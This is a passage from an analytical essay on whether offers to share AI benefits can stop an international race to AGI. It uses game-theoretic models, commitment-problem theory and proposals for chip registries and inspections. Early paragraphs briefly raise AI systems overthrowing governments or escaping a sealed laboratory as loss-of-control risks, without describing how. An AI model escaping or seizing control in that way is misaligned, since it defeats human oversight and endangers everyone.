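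Tegmark's alternative is "tool AI", AI that people can control and that helps them achieve specific goals. Each government would allow tools that meet its safety standards and prohibit systems that do not, including AGI. Tegmark believes the United States and China would each do this without an agreement, because neither government gains by letting a company build something that could overthrow it. They could then press the rest of the world to follow. If he is right, the coalition only needs to persuade China of the danger, without offering it benefits in exchange for restraint, and the coalition should also refrain from building AGI.

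Readers of the essay replied that AGI may turn out to be controllable. Several found existing ideas for controlling it promising, although one accepted that a plan does not justify going ahead without strong evidence that it works. Amodei and Aschenbrenner also accept that losing control is possible but expect to avoid it, so the disagreement is about how likely disaster is.

Another reader pointed out that racing can make sense even if disaster is likely. A government that is sure its rival will race anyway faces much of the danger whatever it does, and may prefer that its own side have a chance of control. Its choice then depends on how likely AGI is to take over, how bad a victory for the rival would be, and whether the rival would stop if it did. Tegmark says little about whether the rival would stop, beyond claiming that restraint serves each side's interests.

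Another problem with relying on national standards is that a government can apply strict rules to consumer products while secretly building AGI for its military. Each side would therefore need either a way to check the other or a shared conviction that AGI is uncontrollable. Checking requires international cooperation, and a shared conviction would require settling the original dispute about risk. One reader added that governments might build a dangerous system in a sealed laboratory just to study it, and would spend more if it sounded more dangerous, unless they believed it would escape. In response to the worry about a rival, Tegmark says that American and Chinese leaders have not yet understood the payoffs. That may be true, but his strategy then depends on both of them changing their minds at about the same time.

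### Adding disaster to the formula

The formula can account for part of Tegmark's objection. Suppose that racing carries a 50 percent chance of a disaster worth 0 to the rival, and that accepting the offer removes this danger. For the rival with p = 0.4, racing is now worth 0.5 × (0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 5) − 8 = 13.5, down from 35. Accepting is still worth 5 + 15q, so the rival takes an offer of 20 if q exceeds about 0.57. Without the risk of disaster, the rival would reject the same offer even if it were certain that the coalition would keep its promise.

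The case for accepting depends on the assumption that doing so removes the danger of an AI disaster. Under the entente strategy, however, the coalition keeps building after the rival has stopped. If the coalition's AI still has a 50 percent chance of causing a disaster, the rival remains just as exposed. Accepting is then worth at most 10, half of 20, which is less than the 13.5 from racing. Even if the rival trusts the promise completely, the coalition must bring the remaining risk below 32.5 percent for accepting to be the better choice. So the fear of disaster favours acceptance only if the leader will be much safer alone than two competitors would be together. That is plausible if the leader uses its lead to slow down, as Justen hopes, but doubtful if it uses the lead to go faster.

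The choice also depends on how bad the disaster would be. A disaster valued at 0 is only a little worse than losing the race, which is valued at 5. If the rival values disaster at −100, a 15 percent chance of it lowers the value of racing to about 13.6, almost exactly as much as a 50 percent chance of a disaster valued at 0. A government that thinks disaster is less likely than Tegmark does can therefore still have reason to accept the offer, provided it believes the leader can avoid the disaster.

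Some proposals avoid this difficulty by asking both sides to stop. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) describes the race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to cooperate if the other does and to race if the other races. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives illustrative payoffs in which each state gets 5 if neither races, while a state that races alone gets 3 and the other gets 0. With payoffs like these, each state needs confidence that the other will stop, rather than an extra incentive to stop itself. A promise to share medicines does little to build that confidence if the state making it is still racing.

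### What formal models of AI races add

The acceptance formula describes one country's choice and treats the race as fixed. Formal models let the competitors respond to each other, so they can also show how an offer affects the race.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early and very simple model of a race to build AI. Several teams each have a level of skill and choose a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Each team's score is its skill minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it and 1 − e to every other team, where e is the enmity between the teams. A disaster is worth 0 to all of them.

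When no team knows anyone's skill, including its own, the teams settle on a safety level of s = μ/(e × n), or full safety if this is above 1. Here μ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking, e is the enmity between teams, and n is the number of teams. With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, safety is 0.5, so there is a 50 percent chance of disaster. Halving the enmity removes the risk completely, while having five teams at full enmity raises it to 80 percent. The exact figures mean little, but lower enmity reduces the risk, and a believable promise to share benefits lowers enmity by making it less painful to lose. Armstrong and colleagues name sharing technology as one way to reduce enmity.

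The coalition could lower e without a condition by promising to share with every loser, including countries that raced. In the acceptance formula, such a promise would have to be worth 80 before the rival with p = 0.4 stopped racing, whereas a guaranteed offer conditional on restraint need only be worth slightly more than 35. But if the rival refuses the conditional offer, it receives nothing and its enmity stays high.

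**The size of the gap.** *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a draft paper, comes closest to modelling the offer itself. In its model, two states accumulate AI knowledge over many periods, and either may eventually discover "transformative AI", which brings a lasting benefit to the state that discovers it and a lasting loss to the other. Research can also cause accidents that hurt both. The states can make a deal in which the laggard does no research and the leader shares one piece of older knowledge for each new discovery, which keeps the gap between them constant. If either state cheats, both race from then on.

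When the everyday benefits of AI are modest, a deal is easiest if the laggard is far behind, which Stafford and Trager call the "Hopeless Laggard" effect. If those benefits are larger, the laggard keeps researching however far behind it is, just as a country in the acceptance formula builds its own AI when losing is worth 15. The leader may then have little reason to share with a distant laggard, because it expects to win anyway. A deal can therefore require a gap large enough for the laggard to agree but small enough for the leader to agree too. In one of their worked examples, the laggard refuses when it is one discovery behind, both agree at two, and the leader refuses at three or more. If everyday benefits are larger still, no gap allows a deal.

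In the model, sharing knowledge can also work when cash cannot. A laggard paid a lump sum can take the money and start racing again. With yearly payments, the leader stops paying once the laggard is too far behind to catch up, and the laggard foresees this and never signs. Knowledge keeps the laggard strong enough to return to the race, so the leader has a continuing reason to deliver. Cash may still leave a country richer after a breakdown, but it does less to prevent one. But the model ends when someone discovers transformative AI, so it covers sharing lesser technology during the race, not Amodei's promise to share the benefits of powerful AI afterwards.

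*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a related draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), finds that without a deal, a state that is far behind tends to give up, while a capable and hostile one is tempted to cut corners on safety because that is its only chance of winning. When such a rival falls behind, the risk of a shared disaster can rise. Export controls that cut p from 0.4 to 0.2 therefore make an offer more attractive, but if the rival still refuses, they may have made a previously equal competitor more reckless.

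Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask when two states would choose to pause work on superintelligence out of self-interest. Each state either races, with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, or pauses. The result depends on how far ahead one state is, how much the winner gains over the loser, how bad a catastrophe would be, and how uncertain the technology is. When the two are nearly equal and catastrophe does not seem bad enough, both race. When catastrophe seems terrible to both, both pause. In between, both states may prefer a joint pause but not trust each other, or the leader may pause while the laggard races to overtake it, which the paper calls "Subversion".

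A credible promise to share benefits would make a joint pause easier to reach by reducing the winner's advantage, so an offer might help bring about a pause even if its recipient never formally accepts it. The paper is a preprint, and two of its authors have posts at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe. The paper's 15 percent figure is an interpretation of expert surveys that vary widely.

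Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two profit-seeking firms, though they think the results might also apply to the United States and China. Each firm chooses how fast to develop AI, while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. Once the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, both face a growing risk of a disaster that would end their profits. The firms can race, or they can "pace" by keeping development in step with safety. Of these two strategies, only racing is stable if the risk is low, either can be stable if it is intermediate, and only pacing is stable if it is high.

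Two competing firms would weigh the extra profit growth from racing against the added danger. Suppose profits would grow 10 percent a year if both raced at full speed, and safety knowledge advances at half that speed. Racing then adds 5 percentage points of growth a year compared with keeping pace with safety knowledge, so both firms do better by slowing down together once racing carries a risk equivalent to more than a constant 5 percent a year. Even then, each firm might race if it expected the other to, so racing can persist at intermediate risk.

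Under pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model, the firm that is behind keeps developing until it catches up, while the leader eventually stops and waits for either safety or its rival to catch up. Under the entente strategy, the follower stops and the leader continues. China would probably find pacing easier to accept because it would not leave China permanently second, but pacing would end the lead that Amodei wants democracies to have.

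The models differ on whether competitors should know each other's progress. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) finds that revealing capabilities can either calm or intensify a race. Armstrong and colleagues find that more knowledge usually raises the risk, because a team that sees a close competitor has more reason to skimp on safety. Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for a while, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. These last two results differ largely because of timing. Armstrong's teams choose their level of safety once, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms can see a rival speed up and respond. A conditional offer is closer to Fudenberg and Koh's model, because the coalition can withdraw benefits when it sees a violation.

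A recipient may also accept the offer and then cheat. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a paper on chips that could help to enforce an AI agreement, sets the value of keeping the agreement at 1 and compares it with the expected value of cheating, which depends on the value of winning, the chance of disaster and the chance that the first state to cheat would win. Suppose that winning is worth 2, losing is worth nothing and a renewed race has a 20 percent chance of disaster. If the other side notices at once, the state that cheats has about an even chance of winning, so the expected value of cheating is 0.8 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.8 and it complies. If it can work in secret long enough to raise its chance to 80 percent, the expected value is 1.28, so it would sign the agreement and break it.

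## Why would the leading coalition keep its promise after it has won?

The coalition needs other countries' cooperation most while the race is undecided, but most of the benefits it promises would arrive after it has won. By then it may need the recipients much less. In the acceptance formula, q is the chance that the coalition keeps its promise. To estimate q, a recipient has to ask what the coalition would gain or lose by keeping its promise after it has won.

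### How rational states can miss a good deal

Political scientists worked out this problem while trying to explain war. War destroys lives and property, so there should always be a settlement that leaves both sides better off than fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why rational leaders sometimes fail to reach one. One reason he gave is that leaders hide or exaggerate their strength and resolve. Another is the commitment problem. No higher authority enforces agreements between states, so a state may be unable to convince another that it will keep terms it would later gain from breaking.

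He illustrates this with two gunslingers in a place without a sheriff. Both would rather live in peace than fight a duel, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back. People who expect to deal with each other again often behave honestly, because a cheat loses the gains from later cooperation. This incentive doesn't protect the gunslingers, because the one who is shot can't retaliate.

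The commitment problem also arises when one state is about to become much stronger. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) shows that bargaining breaks down when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than what the two sides would save by not fighting. Suppose two states dispute a territory that yields 1 a year, and a war would permanently destroy a fifth of that. The rising state has a 30 percent chance of winning a war this year and a 70 percent chance from next year on.

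If the declining state attacks now, it can expect 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 a year. If it waits, the rising state could expect 0.56 a year from a war and will accept no less, which leaves the declining state at most 0.44. The declining state therefore attacks, even if the rising state offers it the whole territory for the first year, provided it cares enough about later years. Both would do better with a permanent split that gave the declining state 0.6 and the rising state 0.4, because a war now is worth only 0.24 a year to the rising state. The rising state would promise this split, but next year it could demand 0.56, and both know that it would. If the rising state's chance of winning rose only to 50 percent, it could demand no more than 0.4, and the declining state would not attack.

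This can happen even if neither side is malicious. In Fearon's argument, the two states understand each other's motives perfectly and those motives never change, yet the declining state attacks because it "fears the peace it will have to accept" later. He applies this to 1914, when German and Austrian leaders feared Russia's growing army. Russia might have wished to promise restraint in the Balkans, but nobody could have enforced the promise, so it was not worth proposing. He thinks this fear made Berlin more willing to risk a war but did not cause the war by itself.

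Some bargains are over sources of power. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union a few tiny islands, largely because it feared Stalin would use them to press for more. A frontier AI programme is similar, since a country that gives it up has less to bargain with afterwards. Powell adds that in a later model of Fearon's, states don't fight over such concessions if each one shifts power only slightly. The weaker side keeps conceding because each time fighting would leave it no better off. A recipient that wound down its AI programme in small steps might likewise never find it worthwhile to leave the deal, and still end up with very little.

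### What changes once the leader has won

The same logic applies to most recipients, even though their alternative to a deal is to build their own AI or do without, rather than to go to war. Suppose a country with a serious AI laboratory accepts the offer and stops training frontier models. At first the leader has good reason to deliver, because the country could restart its programme and become a competitor again. That threat fades as the abandoned programme decays and the leader's models improve. By the time the leader has the powerful AI whose benefits it promised, the country has almost no way to punish it for breaking its promise.

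The technology-sharing deal Stafford and Trager modelled has the same weakness, because the leader stops sharing once it makes the discovery that wins the race. A promise of yearly payments is weaker when discoveries come quickly, because the laggard can predict when the leader will be far enough ahead to stop paying. When progress is slower, the payments may last long enough that the laggard does better to accept them. So if AI speeds up its own development, as Amodei says it has begun to do, promises of money become harder to believe.

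An example with invented numbers shows how the leader's incentives change. Each year, the recipient's cooperation is worth 10 to the leader, because the recipient stays out of the race and helps enforce export controls. The leader gives up 3 by sharing the benefits. Once its lead is decisive, the leader no longer fears being overtaken, and the recipient's cooperation is worth only 1, mostly in trade and goodwill.

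| Situation | Value of cooperation to the leader | Cost of sharing | Yearly gain from keeping the promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before a decisive lead | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| After it, if sharing still costs as much | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| After it, if abundance has made sharing cheap | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The leader would lose 7 a year by breaking its promise before its lead is decisive, but would save 2 a year by breaking it afterwards, unless AI has made the benefits so cheap to provide that the leader still gains by sharing them. It could face this incentive to break the promise even if it was sincere when it made the offer.

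A recipient that foresees this will count on the benefits only until the leader wins. Suppose they are worth 6 a year to the recipient, the coalition promises them for 25 years, and it wins after five. The promise is worth 150 if kept in full but only 30 if the leader stops sharing once it has won. If the recipient sees a 30 percent chance that sharing will become cheap enough to continue, it might put q at about 0.3. In the earlier example, a country with a 10 percent chance of winning the race would accept the offer at that q if a breach returned it to where it started. It would refuse if its dependence on the coalition meant that a breach would leave it with nothing, because q would then have to exceed 0.325.

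The fall from 10 to 1 will vary by country. The Netherlands makes chipmaking machines that the leader could not quickly replace, so its cooperation might stay valuable for years. A country without an AI industry has little leverage to lose. The problem is worst for countries whose main leverage is the AI programme they are giving up, and these are also the countries whose behaviour an offer is most likely to change.

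A breach may also be hard to detect. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, points out that if the United States and China agreed to share their frontier models, either could secretly build a better model and share an inferior one. In one version of Stafford and Trager's model, the laggard cannot see the leader's discoveries. The leader can still share something on a fixed schedule, but if it has nothing new to share when a transfer is due, the laggard cannot tell bad luck from cheating and the deal collapses.

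### Reasons to expect the promise to last

The argument so far treats the leader as a single actor that compares costs and gains each year, and leaves out its reputation, voters and long-standing allies. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) identifies two difficulties with a related promise, that the United States would not use powerful AI to threaten the survival of other countries. The "power shift problem" is that a government's current behavior, and the incentives that restrain it now, may be a poor guide to how it will act once it is far more powerful. The "type shift problem" is that its intentions may change, because new people take office or the same people come to want different things. A promise to share benefits faces both problems, and it demands more than restraint because the leader has to keep giving something away.

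The leading coalition might keep its promise for four reasons. The table gives a rough judgment of whether each would still hold after a change of government, during a security scare, or if the coalition's lead became overwhelming.

| Reason to keep sharing | Change of government | Security scare | Overwhelming lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing is cheap | Usually | For medicines, but probably not for chips or models | Yes |
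| Reputation with other recipients | Partly | Weakly | Probably not |
| Domestic values | Only if they are widely held | Weakly | Uncertain |
| Alliance habits | Mostly | For close allies, if the threat comes from outside | Doubtful |

The most robust reason to keep the promise is that sharing may be cheap, which would be true even if the recipient had no power. If AI makes the coalition's economy many times larger, the cost of sending medicines to a poor country may become trivial. Patell and Guest note that the same growth would also weaken penalties, so a fixed fine that seems large today might not deter the coalition from breaking its promise.

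Even with abundance, some forms of sharing would have downsides. Chips that serve foreign users cannot serve domestic ones at the same time, and the main drawback of handing over model weights is the risk of misuse. In the example, the leader gains only 0.5 a year from continuing to share, so a security scare that made officials count an extra loss of 1 would end the sharing. Governments may also cancel inexpensive programmes they dislike. In 2025 the United States cancelled most of the programmes of its main foreign aid agency, although foreign aid made up only about 1 percent of federal spending.

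Before the leader has won, its reputation gives it a strong reason to keep its promises, because a leader that cheats one of 40 recipients may lose the cooperation of the rest. After a decisive victory, the others may have little left to withhold. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a LessWrong post that applies Fearon's argument to AI, estimates a more than 50 percent chance that a country which alone develops superintelligence would then gain a decisive strategic advantage. By definition, other countries could not meaningfully constrain a state with such an advantage, even if it broke its treaties. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the view that a leader might be able to consolidate its advantage indefinitely.

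Patell and Guest are less sure that such an advantage is possible, partly because the leader would have to reduce the harm from a nuclear rival's retaliation to a tolerable level. They also think rivals might expect any advantage to be temporary. A leader that expects others to catch up would want to be on good terms with them when they do. Even a permanently dominant state might care whether other countries admired or feared it. *The Manhattan Trap* concludes, more pessimistically, that no realistic commitment between states can change their incentives when their survival is at stake. But a dominant leader would not risk its survival by sending out vaccines. In the example, a reputational loss of slightly more than 2 a year would keep it sharing even at the original price.

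Reputation constrains the leader less after a change of government, because a new president can blame the promise on a predecessor and may not feel bound by it. A security scare gives the leader an excuse that other recipients might accept, at least the first time. Patell and Guest point out that a leader planning to exploit its victory has more reason than an honest one to calm its rivals beforehand, so it would make the same early sacrifices. A recipient that has received everything on time for five years has therefore learned fairly little about what will happen once the lead becomes decisive.

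Domestic values could make the leader keep a promise that no longer serves its interests, depending on why it made the promise. Dennis and colleagues distinguish between motives for sharing. A wish to help poorer countries grow could outlast victory, because people there would still be poor. The aim of winning support against a rival would matter much less once the rival was beaten. The entente strategy relies heavily on that aim, although Amodei also appeals to what people owe one another.

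Voters might punish a government that broke its word. Patell and Guest doubt that Americans would do so on behalf of a foreign adversary, particularly if the breach seemed to benefit the United States, though they cite Takei (2025), who concluded from a survey experiment that fear of such punishment can make a government's assurances credible. Voters might have more sympathy for a friendly poor country than for a defeated rival. Still, most rich countries miss the United Nations aid target in ordinary times, and a security scare would give their voters another reason to look after themselves first. Officials' values may also change, and their past conduct is a poor guide because nobody has ever held as much power as a decisive lead in AI might bring.

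Existing allies could rely on habits of cooperation, such as joint military commands, shared intelligence and working relationships between officials who stay in their posts after elections. NATO is an encouraging case, since the United States kept defending its European allies after the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991. But the United States still gained bases and influence in return, which a leader with overwhelming AI might not need. Allies usually draw closer when they face an outside threat, but suspicion that one of them had leaked model weights would divide them. The "less naturally aligned" countries that Amodei hopes to attract lack these habits.

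Close allies face a milder version of the same problem. A government that shares its chipmaking machines or data centres with the leader strengthens a partner that may later need it less. Other coalition members could object if the leader abandoned a recipient, but they may hesitate if they also depend on the leader's models.

### Companies own the models and governments make the promises

In the United States, companies develop and own the frontier models, but the government would make the promise to other countries. Patell and Guest think this split matters little for their subject. The government might buy powerful systems from independent companies, and it has already awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI military contracts with a ceiling of $200 million. It might also become more closely involved in the companies' work. Foreign governments may assume that the companies and the government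 are close anyway. After AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat human champions at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power.

The division between government and company matters much more for benefit sharing. A government can promise not to attack another country without asking any company, but it cannot hand over a model it does not own. It would have to buy access, tax the company and spend the proceeds, or pass a law that compels the company to share. It could more easily block sharing that a company had promised to foreigners, since an export control can do that.

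Companies may also withdraw for their own reasons. Wiaterek and Snoeij observe that firms have weak incentives to invest in much of the developing world, where they expect low profits and regulatory risks. A company could raise its prices, retire an old model, go bankrupt or sell itself to an owner with different plans. If its government took it over, it might no longer control what it had promised abroad. The recipient needs the company to supply the benefit and the company's government to allow it. In an early case, the June 2026 suspension of foreign access to Claude models cut users off from a service they had been buying.

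Each new government might also break the promise. Powell's reasons why a bargain can fail include the inability of one Congress to bind another and the lack of any authority above states. Suppose a company has an 80 percent chance of continuing to supply the benefit over the whole period, and each new government independently has an 80 percent chance of upholding the promise. After three changes of government, the chance that the benefit is still supplied is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41 percent. After five, it is about 26 percent. Promises about the long-term future of AI might have to last through more than five changes of government.

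A government may break a promise that its own country would gain from keeping. In one of Powell's models, a country has two factions that cannot commit to sharing the country's wealth. If winning a war would help the faction in power stay there, it may fight even though the country would do better to settle. Likewise, sharing might bring the leading country a small net gain, but its governing party could win an election by promising to spend all the proceeds of AI at home, and the foreign recipients who would lose cannot vote.

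### The recipient may cheat too

A recipient might take the benefits and secretly build frontier AI. In a version of Stafford and Trager's model where the leader cannot monitor research, a laggard that cheats might win the race, and if its research goes badly, it still receives the leader's older discoveries. However, an accident would expose the cheating and end the deal. Stafford and Trager find that some laggards gain nothing by cheating, for example when transformative AI is a long way off or accidents are very likely or damaging. The leader can safely share with these laggards.

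They also argue that large-scale cheating would be hard to hide, because the cheating country would have to hire many researchers and buy a lot of equipment. A little cheating might even help, since it would make the deal more attractive to a laggard without greatly threatening the leader.

The two sides' fears reinforce each other. A recipient that expects the leader to stop sharing after it wins has a reason to keep a hidden laboratory as insurance, and the leader has a reason to stop sharing sooner if it suspects one. This distrust could lead to war as well as lost benefits. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, judge the probability of a preventive war over human-level AI to be low, but they think a state is more likely to start such a war to protect its own monopoly than to prevent a rival's.

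## What could hold both sides to the agreement?

A recipient has more reason to cheat the longer it can work in secret. In the earlier example, cheating becomes worthwhile once secret work raises the recipient's chance of winning a renewed race above 62.5 percent. The coalition can tolerate some violations if it notices them before they raise the recipient's chance that far. The recipient also needs a way to hold the coalition to its promise, but it has fewer tools.

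### Checking that a country is not training frontier models

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, described a system of checks in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, which he finished in September 2024. The checks would rely on frontier training's need for huge numbers of advanced chips. Many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three companies to watch, while each of the goods on the main nuclear export-control list has 6 to 59 manufacturers.

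He proposes giving every advanced chip an identity number and having makers and sellers report each transfer to a registry. Reports from six companies, including Nvidia and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, would be enough to start. If a chip disappears, its last recorded holder is responsible. Auditors would also check chips at random. If the registry lists a million chips and 10,000 are missing, checking 300 gives auditors a 95 percent chance of discovering that at least one is gone. If only 1,000 are missing, the chance falls to 26 percent. This may be good enough, since a frontier model takes far more than 1,000 chips. But the registry misses chips that a country made itself, and it shows who owns a chip, not who uses it.

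Location checks help find smuggled chips. A server sends a coded challenge to the chip and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip 7,000 kilometres farther away than its owner claims would reply about 70 milliseconds late. Belfield's figure of a few microseconds is far too small. A fast reply proves that the chip is nearby, but a slow one may only mean that the network is busy. The method also misses foreign developers who rent chips that are where they should be. According to Reuters, Nvidia had built such software by December 2025 but planned to make installing it optional for customers.

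An auditor could check for undeclared training runs by sending computing puzzles to a random selection of chips. A chip that answers late may be busy with such a run, and the auditor learns nothing else about its work. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) also proposes requiring a licence for data centres above a certain size, for example 1,000 advanced chips. Operators would account for every chip they bought and report customers who train frontier models. A developer could still try to split its training among several smaller centres, and a cheating government could tell its operators to lie.

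Inspections would help catch such lies. Belfield suggests that inspectors examine only a few randomly chosen chips or racks for tampering, so that they see few trade secrets. They would also need to find undeclared sites. He expects the largest training run of 2030 could need five gigawatts of power, about as much as a city of a million people. A site that large would be hard to hide from satellites, though a smaller one would be easier. Companies may also resist inspections, as American drug firms did in the 1990s when governments were negotiating checks for the Biological Weapons Convention.

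These methods have developed unevenly. According to *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026), Connecticut passed a law in June 2026 creating a pilot programme for independent organisations that assess AI systems against the state's safety goals, and frontier companies already produce much of the evidence an assessor would need. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) points to existing networks through which countries recognise each other's certificates, but says governments still have to extend them to AI. Both developments concern product safety. There is no international inspectorate of the kind Belfield wants, which would visit data centres to check that nobody is secretly training a frontier model.

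Even a complete system would have two gaps. First, *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues) cites estimates that the cost of training a model of a given ability falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost $10 million in four years and could be much easier to train unnoticed. Second, Belfield thinks the agency he proposes would probably consist of American allies, without China. If so, the coalition would have good information about its allies but would still depend on spies and satellites to monitor its main rival.

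### Making trade depend on a certificate

A recipient also has to expect consequences if inspectors catch it breaking the agreement. Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries, not companies, after checking that their laws meet agreed standards and that their regulators can enforce them. Certified countries would refuse to import products made with AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell them chips.

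A country would have to write these trade bans into its law to keep its own certificate. Governments normally hope that others will bear the cost of punishing a violator. Here, a government that failed to impose the bans would also lose its certificate, so violators would be punished unless governments cooperated to prevent it. The scheme could also start without a treaty, since each country would act through its own trade law.

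Under Belfield's version, an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) would monitor individual facilities and companies. A "Secure Chips Agreement", modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), would bar members from selling large quantities of advanced chips to any country that the agency had not found compliant. Stockpiling chips would not help such a country much, because they soon fall behind newer ones. Belfield accepts that critics could call this arrangement as unfair as the NPT, and that large importers such as Saudi Arabia might resent it.

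Neither scheme does much to bind the leader. In Trager and colleagues' plan, national regulators inspect domestic companies. This keeps technical secrets away from an international staff, but recipients must rely on the leader's own regulator. The organisation could refuse to certify the United States, but other members would then have to stop buying American AI products. Trager and colleagues warn that if a few key markets left, the agreement might weaken or collapse.

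A certificate would not guarantee any benefits either. Trager and colleagues expect it to be necessary for buying chips but not sufficient, because governments also restrict sales for other reasons. To turn the scheme into a conditional offer, the coalition would have to accept a duty to sell to certified countries.

### Writing the leader's promise into law

A treaty is the most obvious way to bind the leader, but it needs the consent of two-thirds of the US Senate. A president can make an executive agreement alone, but the next president can drop it the same way. Pax Silica is weaker still because it is non-binding.

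A ratified promise has support beyond one president's party, so it is more likely to survive an election. In the previous section's example, if ratification raised each new government's chance of upholding the promise from 80 to 95 percent, the benefit's chance of surviving three changes of government would rise from 41 to about 69 percent.

But a treaty cannot make the leader stay. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 after giving the required six months' notice. A written agreement may help more by defining a breach. Chatham House, a British research institute, advises countries that align with a superpower to make bilateral agreements that guarantee access and specify when it can be suspended. Without such terms, the leader can describe any suspension as a security measure, and other recipients cannot easily tell whether the leader has broken a promise.

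An American statute might matter more than a treaty for access to AI models, because the quickest way to break the promise is an export control that stops a company from serving foreigners. Congress could require the president to give a partner country 90 days' notice, or to win a vote, before imposing such a control on it. A later Congress could repeal the law, but the partner country would see the repeal coming and could prepare.

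### Small steps, local copies and deposits

The two sides could instead exchange concessions in small steps, so that neither ever risks more than one step. Suppose a country has ten AI research teams and disbands one each year after receiving that year's benefits. If the leader stops delivering after four years, the country still has six teams and has received benefits for each of the four it disbanded.

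After the tenth year, the country has nothing left to withhold but still expects benefits for decades. It could keep three teams permanently, enough to restart a programme, but the coalition might see that as preparation for cheating. Yearly steps may also be too slow, because if AI speeds up its own development, the leader could win before the schedule ends.

Chips and model weights in the recipient country are hard to withdraw, but they protect it better from suddenly losing access to AI than from falling behind. *Challenges to Chokepoints* adds that a country with its own data centre depends on foreign hardware and maintenance instead of foreign models.

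New chip designs could give either side some control over the other's computing. Belfield describes chips that slow down or stop unless another party keeps sending them a signed certificate. The coalition might sell such chips more freely, but a recipient would gain little security from a data centre that Washington could switch off. He also describes "multiparty control", in which chips begin a large training run only after several parties approve it. He discusses this mainly as a way to discourage smuggling, but it could also hold the leader to the agreement. If the leader's own chips required recipients' approval, recipients could block the training of its next model when it stopped sharing the benefits of the last one. For this to work, the leader would have to accept the restriction and prove that it had no unrestricted chips elsewhere.

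The leader could make its promise more credible by paying a deposit that it would lose if it broke the promise. In the earlier example, a leader that had already won saved 2 a year by ending its sharing. If the agreement had 20 years left, it would save 40, ignoring interest, so the deposit would have to exceed 40. Since the benefits cost the leader 3 a year, that is more than 13 years' worth of sharing. Losing even that much might matter little to a country that AI had made many times richer. Shares in AI companies would make a better deposit than dollars, because their value would probably grow with the leader's success.

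A third party would have to hold the deposit and decide when the leader had forfeited it. An allied bank might not be independent enough, since Western governments jointly froze about $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves in 2022, much of it in Belgium. The leader could instead pay the recipient directly, but in Stafford and Trager's model the laggard takes the lump sum and resumes racing. Paying out the deposit only while inspectors find the recipient compliant would reduce that risk.

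### Making the leader need its partners

The leader has less reason to cheat a country whose supplies it cannot replace. In *Forging a Pax Silica*, written a week after the United States announced the Pax Silica coalition, Anton Leicht welcomes basing alliances on technological leverage. Allies would contribute chipmaking, minerals and advanced manufacturing in return for close access to American AI. He thinks shared values have failed to protect alliances from changes in national politics. A deal based on mutual need gives allies less unconditional assurance, but he expects it to last as long as they produce something America wants.

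If the leader ended its sharing after victory, it would save 2 a year. But if the recipient also supplied something irreplaceable worth 4 a year, and stopped supplying it in response, the leader would lose 2 a year overall.

Some supplies create more pressure than others. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits on chips. If it stopped deliveries, the machines it has already sold would keep working for a while, and many of them belong to chipmakers in Taiwan and South Korea, who would suffer along with the Americans. South Korean firms dominate the production of memory chips, which go into every new AI processor. A halt would soon delay new data centres, but the American company Micron makes memory chips too. Minerals may give the longest-lasting leverage, because ore deposits cannot be moved to another country. Leicht adds that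 a country could still lose this advantage by selling its mining rights too cheaply.

Leicht sees several ways mutual dependence could fail. The United States wants to build up at home the same industries that it seeks in its allies, so allies may conclude that they have only a few years before it stops needing them. Close cooperation might even shorten that time, for example if ASML taught American firms to make its machines. Unrelated disputes can also get in the way. Leicht cites reports that Washington halted its side of a technology deal with Britain, apparently to win concessions on trade and foreign policy. He doubts that voters who ignore a deal affecting 1 percent of their economy would ignore one affecting 20 percent. He thinks the United States must offer better terms than the deals would need on their merits.

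An ally's leverage also depends on what else it could do with its supplies. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* notes that American export rules already cover some chipmaking equipment made abroad with American technology, so an ally may be unable to offer its machines to a rival buyer. Belfield suggests allies could build frontier AI without the United States, but doubts the threat is credible, because Taiwan, Japan and South Korea rely on American protection against China. A frontier laboratory outside the United States would also cost $500 billion by Leicht's estimate, according to guywj in *The Future’s Not Set*.

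*How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced*, an essay from the research group Forethought, endorses threats more readily. It proposes that middle powers turn to China if the United States will not give them enough AI for their national security. It also proposes that they keep as much leverage as they can and use it to ensure that superintelligence, when it comes, refuses to help the United States or China disempower them. This would turn temporary leverage into a lasting restraint. But the middle powers would need to be able to inspect how the leader trained its model, and to be assured that it would not train another one without the restriction.

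### A share of control instead of a promise

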